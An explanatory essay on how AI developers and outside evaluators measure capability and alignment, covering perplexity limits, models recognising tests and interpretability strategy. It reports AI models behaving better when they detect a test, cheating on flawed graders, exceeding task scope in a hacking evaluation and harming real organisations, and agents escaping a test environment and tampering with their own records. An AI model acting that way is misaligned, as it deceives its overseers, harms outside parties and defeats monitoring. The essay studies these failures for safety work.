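OpenAI and Anthropic have also debated a general yardstick for capability. On November 30, 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The yardstick suggested by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

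perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*_i),

where *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*_i is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token before seeing it. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing at random among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

Perplexity measures a model's outputs. To calculate it, an evaluator needs the probabilities from the model's last layer, which is more than many customers can see, but doesn't need to know how the earlier layers produced them. Perplexity also shares a weakness with benchmarks, because a model that has memorized the test text will predict it very well.

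Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects it to push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. This training could make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit based on perplexity might miss the kind of progress it was meant to control.

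### When a model recognizes a test

Internal evidence has most clearly influenced how developers interpret alignment tests. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

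Anthropic's interpretability researchers then used a technique called steering. They took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to get a direction *v* associated with being tested, and subtracted it while the model took the tests:

*h*′ = *h* − α*v*,

where *h* is the original activation and α sets the strength of the edit. With this edit, the rate of misaligned behavior was about 8%.

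The original 0% was therefore poor evidence that the model was aligned. The 8% is harder to interpret because the edit only partly removed the model's recognition of tests, and the rate could have been higher without any recognition. But the edit may also have disrupted the model in other ways, and Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of work. A matched control, such as subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size, would help detect them.

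Researchers still had to run the test and grade the model's behavior to get the new figure. A model could also recognize a capability test and deliberately underperform.

By 2026, Anthropic was measuring more systematically how its models recognize tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behavior, and a judge rates it from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that internal signs of recognizing a test are connected to a particular choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached this level, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of the size or direction of recognition's effect on the model's behavior.

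The objection matters because the share of affected transcripts doesn't determine how to correct a test result. Let *q* be the share of transcripts in which the model recognizes the test. Then

measured rate = *q* × rate with recognition + (1 − *q*) × rate without recognition.

Suppose the audit finds bad behavior in 2% of transcripts and *q*, the share in which the model recognizes the test, is 43%. If recognition prevents all bad behavior, the rate when the model doesn't recognize the test is 0.02/0.57, or about 3.5%. If recognition makes no difference, that rate is 2%. If the model misbehaves only when it recognizes the test, the rate is zero. The calculation assumes that the two groups of transcripts are otherwise alike and that the tools detect every case of recognition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more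 often than the company believes.

A simple behavioral experiment can estimate the effect of telling a model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, falling from 57% to 53%.

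peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from one environment. They also don't establish how often the model recognizes a test without being told. Internal signals could help with that, and the two kinds of evidence would be more informative together than apart.

In another check, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grading had exploitable flaws, though it almost never cheated in most of the environments built to catch cheating. Among other things, it did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test timed. A score on such a task would overstate the model's ability, and peralice discovered the cheating by reading what the model had done.

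### When a model thinks a real situation is a test

A model can also treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Mythos 5's hacking abilities with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the scope of the task in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organizations.

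In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident for AISI using simulated versions of the test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's written reasoning mentions a simulation.

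This is sensible, because otherwise a model could excuse almost anything it did in a test. Internal evidence may help assess such excuses. In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had reported that the model's internals indicated it was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive as it took them. But a signal labeled "transgressive" might just respond to descriptions of rule-breaking in general.

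### Two interpretability teams change direction

The two best-known industry teams in the field have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, saying it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, both its own and others', and that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that carry out long tasks.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations for a given level of sparsity, but later decided it had learned little from this about whether they were useful. It also ran more practical tests. The team had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoders would hold up better when inputs changed, but they mostly did not, and attempts to remove knowledge from models had similarly poor results. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, sparse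 autoencoders did no better than a direction taken from a single pair of prompts.

The Google DeepMind team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things that nobody was looking for. For example, they helped reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team thinks building a dataset for it will usually work better.

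The team now starts with a concrete task that stands in for a larger safety goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops something more complex only if they fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) draws the same lesson from Sonnet 4.5. Under this rule, an evaluator would rely on an internal explanation of capability only if it outperformed a well-designed behavioral test.

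Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Its main aim used to be a full understanding of how models work, but it has found this difficult to achieve and now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

One main reason for wanting internal evidence is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than its earlier models. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

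This is a strong reason to look inside a model to find out why it did something or to catch it misbehaving, but a weaker reason to use internal evidence for capability. A correct answer to a hard problem is evidence that the model can solve such problems even if it doesn't show its work, and an evaluator can measure that ability by having the model answer immediately.

Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense against misbehavior. Evaluators therefore have little reason to rely on them alone to certify a capability.

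### The case for aiming at full understanding

Critics of the new approach argue that practical tasks are a poor guide to which research will matter. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. A rule that research should produce useful results within ten years might have excluded the work of both.

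*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a more specific objection. Interpretability has overhead that behavioral methods don't, so if both are judged on the same task, the internal methods that stay in use will be those that scored well, whether or not they led to any understanding. The essay's example is tools that put activations into words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular description, and the tool may describe thoughts the model never had.

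The second objection applies to the kind of monitor Anthropic uses and is a good reason to test such descriptions with interventions. But practical tasks can test understanding too. In one study that Google DeepMind cites, researchers used extra training to give a model a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to identify it. A team can also predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behavior and then test that prediction.

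Google DeepMind describes ambitious research as one bet among several and doesn't think it should stop. ARC's attempt to deduce average scores from a network's weights is one such bet. The argument from Newton and Darwin supports funding this work, but it doesn't justify trusting an unfinished explanation in an evaluation.

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six orientations in the field. Others include studying how mechanisms form during training and getting models to interpret themselves. They ask whether understanding models makes them safer, and say it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures that behavioral methods miss. They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence, and they see mechanistic interpretability as one methodology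 among many.

### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators often can't use internal evidence. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's API, which lets customers send prompts to a model and receive answers. Anthropic also answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a researcher. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on the model's strong performance at speeding up the training of a small language model and on what Anthropic had told METR.

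An evaluator with only this kind of access has to trust the developer's results from any steering or probing experiment. METR also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

Both companies have since given some outsiders closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, an arrangement it compared to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

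Outside evaluators can get closer access to a company without getting access to a model's activations. METR has used "much more internal information" to assess how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but "internal" here means internal to the company. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, so its agreement is the most natural one for outside examination of the networks themselves.

The work required also varies widely with the claim. Researchers can derive a steering direction from two prompts, and Google DeepMind describes probes as a way to build effective monitors that use few resources. Reviewing every audit transcript with interpretability tools takes more work, and explaining a whole mechanism takes far more. Developers could instead design networks to be easier to interpret from the start, but Google DeepMind sees no sign that this will become cheap enough for the most advanced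 models.

Sometimes the model is no longer available to investigators. In July 2026, AI agents working on a hacking benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post about the investigation, Henry (2026) writes that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its researchers. By Henry's count, the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear in METR's 91-page report.

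The transcripts were not fully reliable either. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their own records, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful small-scale tampering. With the weights, investigators could have rerun the model on the transcripts to recalculate its activations, but for an altered passage they would have gotten the activations for the altered text. To learn what the model had originally computed, they would have needed an accurate transcript or a recording of the original activations.
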